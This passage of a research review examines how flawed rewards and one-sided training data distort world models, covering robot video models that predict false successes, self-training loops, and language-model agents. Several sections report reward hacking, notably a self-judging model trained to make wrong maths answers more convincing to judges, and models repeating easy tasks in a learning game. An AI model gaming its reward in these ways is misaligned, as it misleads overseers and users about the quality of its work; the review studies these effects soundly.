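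The researchers then trained two world models to predict camera images from the robot's actions. Each model learned from the same demonstrations, plus 200 recorded attempts that included both successes and failures. These attempts came from the earlier policy for one model and the final policy for the other. Sun and colleagues tested both models on 100 new attempts by five intermediate versions of the policy, so neither model had an obvious advantage.

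The model trained on data from the broader policy predicted the next four images better, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels against 26.8, or roughly a fifth less squared error per pixel. Its advantage was the same size for the following four images (25.2 against 24.1), which each model had to predict from its own earlier predictions. It also did better on both sets of images by a measure of how different images look to people.

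Both policies had the same number of recorded attempts, so this is good evidence that the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. But the evidence comes from one task and one pair of policies, and the broader policy was also more successful, so its attempts may have differed in other useful ways. The researchers varied the policy's breadth by stopping training at different points. A flawed reward can also narrow a policy, but the experiment does not show that narrowing it this way would do the same damage.

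### Experiments with flawed rewards

The evidence that flawed rewards change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence about how they affect world models. When Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell sharply in four cases once the agent's network passed a certain size. The larger networks switched to a different strategy, such as stopping the car on the ramp. In the epidemic simulation, where the flawed reward left out political costs, larger networks imposed restrictions well before there were visible signs of infection.

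Such changes would also alter the data an agent gathers. For example, some agents in the video game exploited a bug that kept their plane stationary at the start of the level while the game continued. A world model trained on their experience would contain almost nothing about the rest of the river. Pan and colleagues did not test this effect, because they measured only rewards and behaviour.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have put different flaws into a task reward, kept everything else the same and measured the resulting world models. Chen and colleagues varied the reward and measured the models, but their task rewards were accurate. The mismatched targets in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* affected the model directly instead of through the data the agent gathered.

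The closest recent experiment tests a flawed exploration bonus. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 cells, each showing the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern is fixed, so a model can learn it, while in the other half the pattern is random on every visit. The agents' only goal was to learn an accurate model, and they all used the same type of neural network.

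A natural but flawed choice is to reward the agent for visiting cells that its model predicts badly. The random cells always remain unpredictable, so the agent keeps receiving reward for them however often it visits. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that cannot stop watching a screen full of static. Bhaskara and Wang's method subtracts an estimate of the error that learning cannot remove. The table shows the results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

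| What the agent received a reward for | Recent time in the learnable half | Model's error in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 0% | 7.11 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar locations | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 95.3% | 1.74 |

A model that predicted a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$. The agent with the flawed reward therefore ended up with a model no better than this blind guess, in an area where moving at random was enough to learn a good deal. Only the reward differed between the agents, so this shows that the flawed reward damaged the agent's world model by changing its behaviour.

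Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the error. An agent rewarded for going to cells it had visited less often spread its visits widely, yet its error was 5.59, more than twice that of random movement. The experiment also used an exploration bonus as the agent's whole reward, whereas an agent with a flawed task reward would normally have some other reason to move around. The grid was small, artificial and designed to contain a trap, and Bhaskara and Wang have yet to test larger environments such as video games and simulated robots.

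## Experiments on robot world models trained mostly on successes

Engineers now train large world models to predict what a robot's cameras will show after it acts. Most of the training recordings show the robot completing its task, because people set out to record successes or kept only the attempts that worked. Several studies from 2026 found that these models often predict success for actions that fail. These studies are strong evidence that skewed data lead to a wrong model, in systems far larger than simulated bacteria or a grid of 900 cells. They are weaker evidence about flawed rewards, because people usually chose the data.

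### How a robot world model predicts

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms that a robot world model's predictions can take. A video model predicts camera images, which people can inspect, but it may use capacity on texture and lighting. A latent model predicts a compressed numerical description of the scene, which makes planning efficient but hides physical detail. Engineers use these models to generate training data, compare possible actions and train a robot's policy without a real robot.

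*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such video model. It receives five images (one fixed reference image and the four most recent) and the robot's next eight actions. Each action has seven numbers: three for moving the arm, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. The model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into eight new images. The last four become the recent images for the next round, so an error in one round carries over into the next.

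The actions come from a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate reward model estimates from the world model's generated images whether the robot has completed the task. The world model receives no instruction and predicts no reward.

### Why the data contain few failures

People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task, so nearly all of them succeed. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that failures are rare in robot datasets and that people often filter out the few that occur. They suggest that a model trained on such data may predict mainly from the scene. If every recording that starts with a gripper above a cup ends with the cup in the air, the model can predict a lift without using the actions.

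Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose the data contain only one action, $a = \pi(x)$, for each situation $x$. For any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts success from the situation and the action, the model

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

ignores the action and fits the data equally well. Now suppose the data contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A model that ignores the action can do no better than give both a 50% chance of success. Its total logarithmic loss on the pair is then $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$, whereas a model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

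The proof shows that one-sided data allow a model to ignore actions, but a trained network may still learn something about an untried action from similar situations. In Esponda and Pouzo's terms, strong identification fails because models that fit the data equally well make different predictions about actions missing from the data.

Keeping only successful recordings in effect filters the data by the true reward, so it leaves gaps even when success is measured correctly. A flawed reward would leave out different recordings, but none of these studies varied the reward, so they don't show which ones.

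### Success predicted for actions that should fail

Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations. They took action sequences that complete a task and altered each in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it, while keeping the starting image the same. They define optimism bias as the share of failing sequences for which the model shows the robot succeeding.

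The bias ranged from 13% to 87%, and nine of the 12 configurations showed success more often than failure. The bias was lowest in Wan 2.1, a general video model that received the altered actions as a written description. A description of a failure may be easier to follow than raw motor commands. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a similar bias in latent models trained only on expert demonstrations.

The most informative comparison covers two sizes of the DreamDojo model before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, nearly all of which show successful attempts.

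| Model | Normal tasks completed in the video | Failing actions shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before | 14% | 51% |
| Smaller, after | 92% | 77% |
| Larger, before | 18% | 87% |
| Larger, after | 92% | 87% |

The smaller model became better at showing normal tasks and worse at showing failures, as expected if training on successful recordings makes a model predict success too often. But a model that rarely produces a recognisable success will also rarely produce a false one, so some of the increase in false successes may reflect better video. The larger model's first row is hard to explain, because the model apparently showed success far more often for failing actions than for working ones. An automated judge scored the videos and agreed with human annotators just over 85% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

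Yang and colleagues also inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues made similar alterations in a simulator, from mild to severe, 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still completed the task. Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, depending on how strongly its designers altered the actions.

### Models that barely respond to the action

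A model can also make nearly the same prediction for good and bad actions without being optimistic about either. Xu and colleagues call this failure insensitivity. They tested for it in Cosmos Policy, which predicts the robot's actions, future images, and a value for its expected success.

The system predicted a value above 0.5 for 79% of the 484 sequences that failed in the simulator. The average predicted value was 0.601 for the failing sequences and 0.603 for the successful ones they were derived from. On another set of tasks, the system predicted low values for almost everything, so it predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also predicted failure for 99.7% of successes.

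A shortage of failures cannot fully explain this, because 300 of the 2,000 records in the official training data were failed attempts. Xu and colleagues suspected that the data lacked examples of different actions taken from the same starting point. They trained the system further on 822 altered sequences, of which 242 had failed and 580 had succeeded when run. Optimism fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs. In the main run, the probability that a random success received a higher value than a random failure rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.74. However, the share of successes that the system classed as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

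They then compared two sources of failures, using 140 failures from each and the same successful data. With failures from altered demonstrations, the average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.124. With fresh failures from the robot's own policy, it was only 0.014. This supports their suspicion, but the test sequences contained the same kinds of alteration as the first set, which gave that set an advantage.

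The problem also appeared on a real robot arm picking up a cup. After training on successful demonstrations in that setting, the video model Ctrl-World predicted how 71 failed attempts would end. For 65 of them, the predicted ending was numerically closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the bias. In a later test, it classed 13 of 15 predictions as successes, while human raters saw a success in only eight. After the repair, the measure still counted six successes and the raters saw none.

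Better predictions did not make the robot more successful. On the simulated tasks, its average success rate was 96.6% with the repaired system and 96.8% after the same amount of extra training on the official data. In a simulated kitchen, one repaired version was better at distinguishing between actions, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before the repair. Cosmos Policy produces actions as well as predictions, so training it on failed sequences can also teach it to repeat the failed actions. When the researchers stopped the model from learning those actions, it opened the drawer in 20 of 30 attempts.

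### Objects that stay where they are

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, measured how accurately five pretrained video models predict the movement of objects during contact. They tested the models on simulated grasps, about half of which involved failure, and tracked points on each object over 16 images. They compared the models with a static predictor, which repeats the first image and so predicts no movement.

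The static predictor's average error was 9.38 pixels. The five models had errors between 8.40 and 9.60, and two did worse than the static predictor. The five models tended to leave objects near their starting positions even when the gripper pushed or turned them. Cosmos3 Nano, for example, beat the static predictor by 38% on gripper movement but by only 3% on object movement.

Zhao and colleagues also ran 100 pairs of different action sequences from the same starting image and measured how well Cosmos3 Nano predicted the difference between the two outcomes. Its error was 21% larger than that of the static predictor, which always predicts no difference.

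A lack of failures is probably only part of the reason. Cosmos3 Nano's error was 9.4 pixels on clips that involved failure and 8.7 on the rest, so it did poorly on both. The simulated scenes may also have looked different from the models' training data.

To provide the missing experience, the researchers shifted, rotated or mistimed simulated grasps and recorded what happened. The dataset has 62,125 simulated trajectories, of which 13,577 involve failure. They also recorded 300 real failures solely for testing. Training on a selection in which nearly half the data came from failed attempts reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 25%, or by 28% with two additional training objectives. With those objectives, its squared error per pixel on the real failures fell by about 15%. But training on the same data increased DreamDojo's object error from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels.

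In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the mix of training data for Cosmos3 Nano. The results are direct evidence that changing the data can make the model wrong. The table shows the average object error in pixels.

| Training data | Failed grasps, gripper closed | Failed contact, gripper open | Successful holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
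| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

Training only on successful holding gave the best predictions of holding and the worst predictions of failure. Adding closed-gripper failures reduced the error on such failures by 18% and raised the error on holding by 3%. The theory of visit-weighted error predicts a trade-off like this when a model cannot fit everything equally well. Training on either kind of failure also improved predictions of the other, so the network did not learn about each kind separately.

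### Data from the robot's own practice

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a world model's predictions with what a real robot arm did. The tasks included stacking blocks, opening books and scooping snacks into a bowl. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on expert demonstrations alone, and another on the same demonstrations plus the robot's own attempts. They then replayed recorded actions in both versions and checked 50 clips in which the robot touched something, 30 successes and 20 failures.

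The version trained only on demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures, while the version that also learned from practice did so in one. The second version improved only on failures. It correctly predicted slightly fewer successes (26 of 30, compared with 28), so its additional data didn't improve its predictions generally. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training on demonstrations alone makes a model optimistic.

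In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger improvement that is harder to interpret. They adapted a video model to a robot arm using human demonstrations, recordings of the robot practising by reinforcement learning, or both. On unseen recordings of practice, the signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted images was 10.3 decibels after training on demonstrations, 28.4 after practice recordings and 29.7 after both. Squared error was roughly 65 times lower with practice recordings alone than with demonstrations alone.

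A ratio of 10.3 decibels means the typical pixel was wrong by about 30% of the full brightness range. The model trained on demonstrations therefore failed to reproduce the scene itself, as well as misjudging outcomes. Each task had only 20 demonstrations, and the practice recordings resembled the test more closely than the demonstrations did. Xue and colleagues credit the variety of the practice data, including failures and recoveries, but the comparison does not separate the effect of failures from these other differences.

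In both studies, a robot trying to succeed gathered more useful data than people demonstrating success. A learner that pursues an accurate reward still makes many mistakes, at least early on, so its data include what happens when an action goes wrong. This advantage would probably shrink as the robot improved and failed less often.

The system built by Guo and colleagues is close to one in which a flawed reward could distort the world model. A learned reward model labels generated attempts as successes or failures, and the policy learns only from the successes. The updated policy then makes the real attempts that train the next version of the world model. If the reward model labeled failures as successes, it could change both the policy and the data the policy gathers next, though the experiments did not test this. The researchers also trained the world model on the robot's failures, which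 should offer some protection.

### How a policy learns from false successes

Training a policy on a real robot is slow and can cause damage, so engineers increasingly train policies inside a world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the world model can generate a video of a successful grasp when the real robot fails. If training rewards the generated grasp, the policy learns to repeat an action that does not work. This is called model exploitation, and it gets worse as the policy changes, because its actions differ more and more from those in the world model's training data.

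Chen and colleagues train the policy by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose two of eight generated attempts appear to succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. Each apparent success then has an advantage of 1.62, and each failure has one of -0.54. If one of the two apparent successes would fail on a real robot, the policy still learns as much from it as from the genuine success.

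To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues trained another model to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video is, with a score $H$ between 0 and 1. They then reduce the reward $R$ to

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.3$, and scores of 0.1 for the genuine success and 0.8 for the false one, the advantages become 1.86 and 1.34. The policy still learns from the false success, but less than from the real one. The penalty also does nothing about a reward model that wrongly approves an accurate video, in which case the policy would be hacking its reward.

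The penalty had mixed results in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It raised the success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% on tasks that vary the layout of objects, and from 49.6% to 52.2% on tasks that vary the objects. On tasks that vary the goal, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a stronger penalty raised it to 66.2%. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts with the penalty, compared with 29 for the method of Jiang and colleagues. These results suggest that unreliable video does some harm, but they do not show how much of it comes from false successes.

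Policies usually improved despite the errors. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, their method raised the average success rate in LIBERO from 40.5% to 69.5%. *WMPO* (2025), an earlier method that also trains the policy on generated video, reached 50.9% but brought no improvement on the longest tasks, where prediction errors have more time to accumulate. *WoVR+* (2026) says that how to make such training reliable is still insufficiently studied.

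World models can also predict false successes when their training data contain plenty of failures. Jiang and colleagues trained their world models on attempts by the policy, which at first failed more often than it succeeded. Their results are therefore about how a wrong model leads to bad decisions, and cannot show that a shortage of failures caused the models' errors. World models do not always miss failures. In real-robot examples from *WMPO*, the model correctly predicted several failed attempts to fit a square onto a stick, but missed one in which the square got stuck.

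Like other overestimates, a false prediction of success should eventually be corrected once the real robot tries the action and fails. To get such corrections, Jiang and colleagues collect 1,000 new attempts with the improved policy and train the world model on them. But if engineers kept only the successful attempts, they would discard the failures that could correct the model, and it could make the same false prediction in the next round of training.

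## Experiments on language models that learn from their own output

Developers can train a language model on its own output by having it generate many answers and keeping the ones that score well. If the score favors pleasing answers even when they are false, such answers can become more common with every round. Experiments clearly show that this filtering changes a model's answers, but there is much less evidence that it changes the model's underlying predictions of what will happen. The most useful experiments on that question involve agents that act in simulated environments.

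### How the loop works

A typical round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A reward scores the answers. The score may come from people, from a program that checks results, or from a language model acting as a judge.
3. A filter keeps the answers with the best scores.
4. Developers train the model on those answers, and the new model starts the next round.

Unlike the delivery robot, a language model in this loop writes its own records, so false statements can enter the data directly.

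The model's answers don't always reflect its world model, meaning the expectations in its weights and notes. A chatbot might learn that people like to hear their plans will work, and tell them so, yet still predict failure correctly when asked for a forecast. Researchers have to test predictions as well as answers to find out whether the world model has changed.

### The filtering update

Suppose that in round $t$ the model gives answer $y$ with probability $p_t(y)$, and the filter keeps that answer with probability $k(y)$. Out of $N$ answers, about $N p_t(y)$ are $y$, and the filter keeps about $N p_t(y)\,k(y)$ of those. Dividing by the total number of answers kept gives the share of $y$ in the new training data. A model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce that share:

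$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,k(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\,k(y')}$$

Each round therefore multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of passing the filter, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model gives a true answer 60% of the time and a false but pleasing one 40% of the time. The filter keeps 50% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. After one round, the false answer's share is $0.24/(0.24+0.30)$, or 44%. The odds of a false answer grow by a factor of $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ each round, so after five rounds they are $(0.4/0.6) \times 1.2^5 \approx 1.66$, or a share of 62%.

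| Rounds | False answers | True answers | Answers that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 54% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 56% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | 60% |

A developer who watched only the last column would see slow improvement. If the filter kept true answers more often than false ones, the model would become more accurate by the same arithmetic, which is why self-training can work well.

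The calculation assumes a perfect fit, unlimited samples, a fixed filter and no fresh data from outside the loop. In practice, training on one answer also changes the model's other answers, and rare answers can disappear by chance when samples are limited.

### Collapse without a filter

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on this kind of loop, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each generation of a model on unfiltered text from the previous one, and they call the resulting decline "model collapse". At first the models lose rare events, and later their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

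Chance alone can cause this. If a training set has $M$ samples, an answer with a probability below $1/M$ appears less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return. Shumailov and colleagues show that, even when each model fits its data perfectly, only one answer eventually remains, and each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. The false answer in the example would therefore take over in 40% of cases without a filter, and in every case with the filter and unlimited samples.

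The main experiment used Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between at each step, was 34 after training on the real text. When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

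Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each generation write a new dataset of the same size. The error on real test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

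Their theory for linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ as much, and the total stays below $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times the first generation's error. Accumulating data protected image models less completely, and their error still rose slowly. The faces they generated kept major features but lost details such as glasses.

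Later work treats collapse as avoidable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data, which developers can counter by keeping old data or regularly adding real data. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating generated data can still leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. The early experiments show that changed data can lead to a wrong model, but they used small models and no reward, so they reveal little about training that selects answers by score.

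### What people's choices do to the data

When a model learns from its own output, users' choices can filter the training data even if nobody designed a filter. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. One public dataset consists of these enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when a model learns repeatedly from such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

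In their theory, a user sees $K$ samples and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward for sample $x$. As $K$ becomes very large, the update approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the filtering update with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the chance of passing. Choosing between only two samples is a weaker filter. If $e^{r}$ is 1.2 times as large for the false answer as for the true one, choosing between two samples raises the false answer's share from 40% to 42% in the first round, compared with 44% under the filtering update.

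Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average value of $e^{r}$ rises in every round until only samples with the highest reward remain. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning on the reward with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for departing from the original model. Retraining therefore optimises the reward, under a penalty that weakens each round, even though nobody set out to optimise it.

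One experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user selected 2,500. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced almost nothing but aeroplanes.

A second reward was an image classifier's confidence, whatever the object. This is a plausible measure of quality and was not designed to favour any kind of object. But the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the model's output became increasingly unbalanced. The original photographs were evenly divided among the ten kinds, so the model now misrepresented how common each kind was. The experiment connects a flawed reward to a wrong model, although the model made no decisions that could show whether the error mattered.

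When two thirds of each training set came from real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal. In the two-answer example, if half of each training set comes from an outside source in which 40% of the answers are false, the false answer settles at about 45% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the outside data if selected samples make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, which is less than a quarter for a choice among four images.

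Real data help less when someone manipulates which outputs are selected for training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect image models from deliberately corrupted selections.

People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by moving users' preferences slightly towards the average output in each round. Without outside data, any kind of output can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. The outcome then depends on where the loop began, as it did for the chatbot that could settle on either agreeing or correcting. With enough outside data, the loop ends at the same point wherever it starts.

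### Traits that mostly do not grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that when each generation of a language model learns from the last, a slight tendency, such as flattering users, seldom grows into a strong one without a preference to drive it. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and trained each new generation on its predecessor's output. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

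When models were trained only to copy their predecessor's output, traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. In one set of experiments, where the models learned from free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points, the researchers' threshold for growth, in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to the number of initial examples. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth generation.

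Under the filtering update, if every answer has the same chance of entering the next training set, the probabilities should not change, apart from random drift. With larger training sets, which reduce that drift, traits stayed at about the same level for up to 20 generations.

Roe and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They always labelled the latest model's answers as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who like each new version better. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from the last one's weights, but mostly did not when each generation started again from the original weights. This suggests that a lasting preference and continued training of the same weights both matter to the growth.

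A high trait score does not necessarily indicate a strong belief. One model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism by producing little except repeated lucky emojis.

### Judges that reward convincing mistakes

Roe and colleagues chose the preferred answers by their source, but in many newer training methods the model judges its own answers, so any flaw in its judgement becomes a flaw in its reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on 1,319 school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the solutions, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low, and separately checked its answers against the correct solutions.

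Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, keeping the method and data the same. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from the flawed reward, not the training method.

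The number of wrong answers barely changed, but they became more convincing. In one run, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Judges from other developers also accepted more wrong answers. A panel of three judges that had to be unanimous accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over the three runs.

This result differs from what the simple filtering update predicts. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so the filter favoured correct answers. If all the problems were alike, one round would have raised accuracy from 21% to about 28%. The difference probably arises because a model can learn a convincing style from a few examples and apply it to every problem, while learning that one sum is correct helps little with the next.

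The damage depends on how many mistakes the model makes. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $g$ of correct ones, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - a g \;\le\; 1-a$$

A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore have a gap of at most 10 points. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, they were right on 76% to 88% of problems before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

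In a further test, Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted only 1%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, so its bad verdicts did not come from ignorance of the mathematics, and they are poor evidence that it had a false model of anything. Zhou's experiment strongly supports the claim that a flawed reward changes behaviour, but it did not test whether the trained model came to believe its own wrong answers.

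Some methods don't use a separate verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to an answer. Using this reward in the update of Ferbach and colleagues squares each probability before rescaling. A false answer that starts at 40% falls to 31% after one round and 4% after three. One that starts at 60% rises to 69% after one round and 96% after three. The reward therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

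### Agents trained to predict what happens next

Agents give researchers a clearer way to test predictions, because the environment returns an actual result. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict observations in ALFWorld. One version was rewarded for matching the true next observation, another for matching a real observation from an unrelated step, and the third at random, by coin flip.

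The table shows the results when the agents could choose from a list of possible actions.

| What decided the reward | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Unrelated observation | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on unrelated observations made the agent's predictions much worse, but the agent succeeded three times as often as before. Across 710 decision points, the odds of a true observation over a false one were about 9,800 times as high under the model trained on true observations as under the model trained on unrelated ones. After reasoning, however, the two models chose similar actions.

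The coin-flip reward contained no information about the environment, but it still widened the range of tasks the agent could solve. True observations mainly made the agent more likely to succeed on any one attempt. When the agents had to write their own actions without a list, the one trained with the coin-flip reward solved 74% of tasks at least once, compared with 53% for the one trained on true observations.

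All the trained agents considered alternative actions more often and repeated themselves less. The agent spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of actions and observations before training, and 2% after training with coin-flip rewards. A coin flip favours no answer on average, so the improvement presumably came from other parts of the training, such as a small bonus for varied output, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Random rewards also helped on a set of web-browsing tasks, but less, with the share of tasks solved at least once rising from 35% to 40%.

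These results weaken the case that a wrong world model leads to bad decisions, at least for this kind of agent. A language model can learn to make false predictions when asked for them without relying on those predictions when it acts, and the task instructions did not require the agents to predict results before choosing. A robot that plans by searching inside its world model does rely on its predictions when it acts. The experiment also did not test whether a flawed reward distorts the world model through the data an agent gathers, because another model had collected the training examples in advance.

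### Agents that choose what to practise

Language models that choose their own goals can also leave gaps in what they know. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a game that 175 people had already played. Players chose which of six potions to make, then tried to find the right sequence of ingredients. After 144 free choices, they took a surprise test on every potion.

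People succeeded on 40% of their attempts during practice and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during practice, but their scores fell sharply in the test. They had kept making potions whose recipes they already knew, so they had learned little about other potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more and scored almost perfectly. The researchers call the repetition reward hacking, although the models were never told to aim for a high success rate. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B but did not remove it.

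The models' weights did not change during the game, so they learned only from the record of earlier attempts in their prompts. That record had too little information about the potions they had neglected, and they failed for lack of knowledge. The test does not show that they held false beliefs about those potions.

### False beliefs in written notes

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, found false beliefs in a form that people can read and edit. They placed thirteen copies of Eko, an agent that used the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there with no assigned task or reward, only a description of itself as curious and easily bored. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

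The researchers then gave each agent one-hour tasks and compared it with new agents that had no notes. Experience usually helped. When the task was to put as many objects as possible on the highest point of the island, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the new ones 3.5. But experience gave no advantage in building the tallest possible tower, and two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any new agent's.

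Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had written in its notes that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this false belief and ran the original and edited agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since the two versions differed only in their notes, this is direct evidence that a false belief can cause bad decisions.

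The same method showed how much agents relied on true notes. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. Without its notes on this technique, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. A note could also help with one task and hurt another. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks while jumping. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point, but in the other task it got more objects there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

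Agent 12 shows how an agent's behaviour can limit what it learns. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes on the ground. It never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one, either during its 30 hours or in the later tests. The other twelve agents recorded the technique. No reward led agent 12 to prefer making shapes, but a reward for attractive patterns could plausibly have a similar effect on many agents at once.

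Cloos and colleagues report that agents rarely deleted their notes, so a false one could last, much like a bad first impression in the hot stove effect. But the agents could still act against their notes. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. It later tried again from a greater height and succeeded, then used the rock to climb to the highest point on the island.

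## Evidence from recommender systems and predictive policing

A recommender system learns what people like from their reactions to the items it shows them. It therefore gathers plenty of data about what it already recommends and little about everything else. Predictive policing software can create a similar loop, because patrols find crimes only where they go, and the software sends them where they found crimes before.

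There is strong evidence that these systems shape their own data. Errors in the resulting models are harder to measure, because researchers rarely know what users would have thought of items they never saw, or how much crime went unrecorded.

### What a recommender learns from clicks

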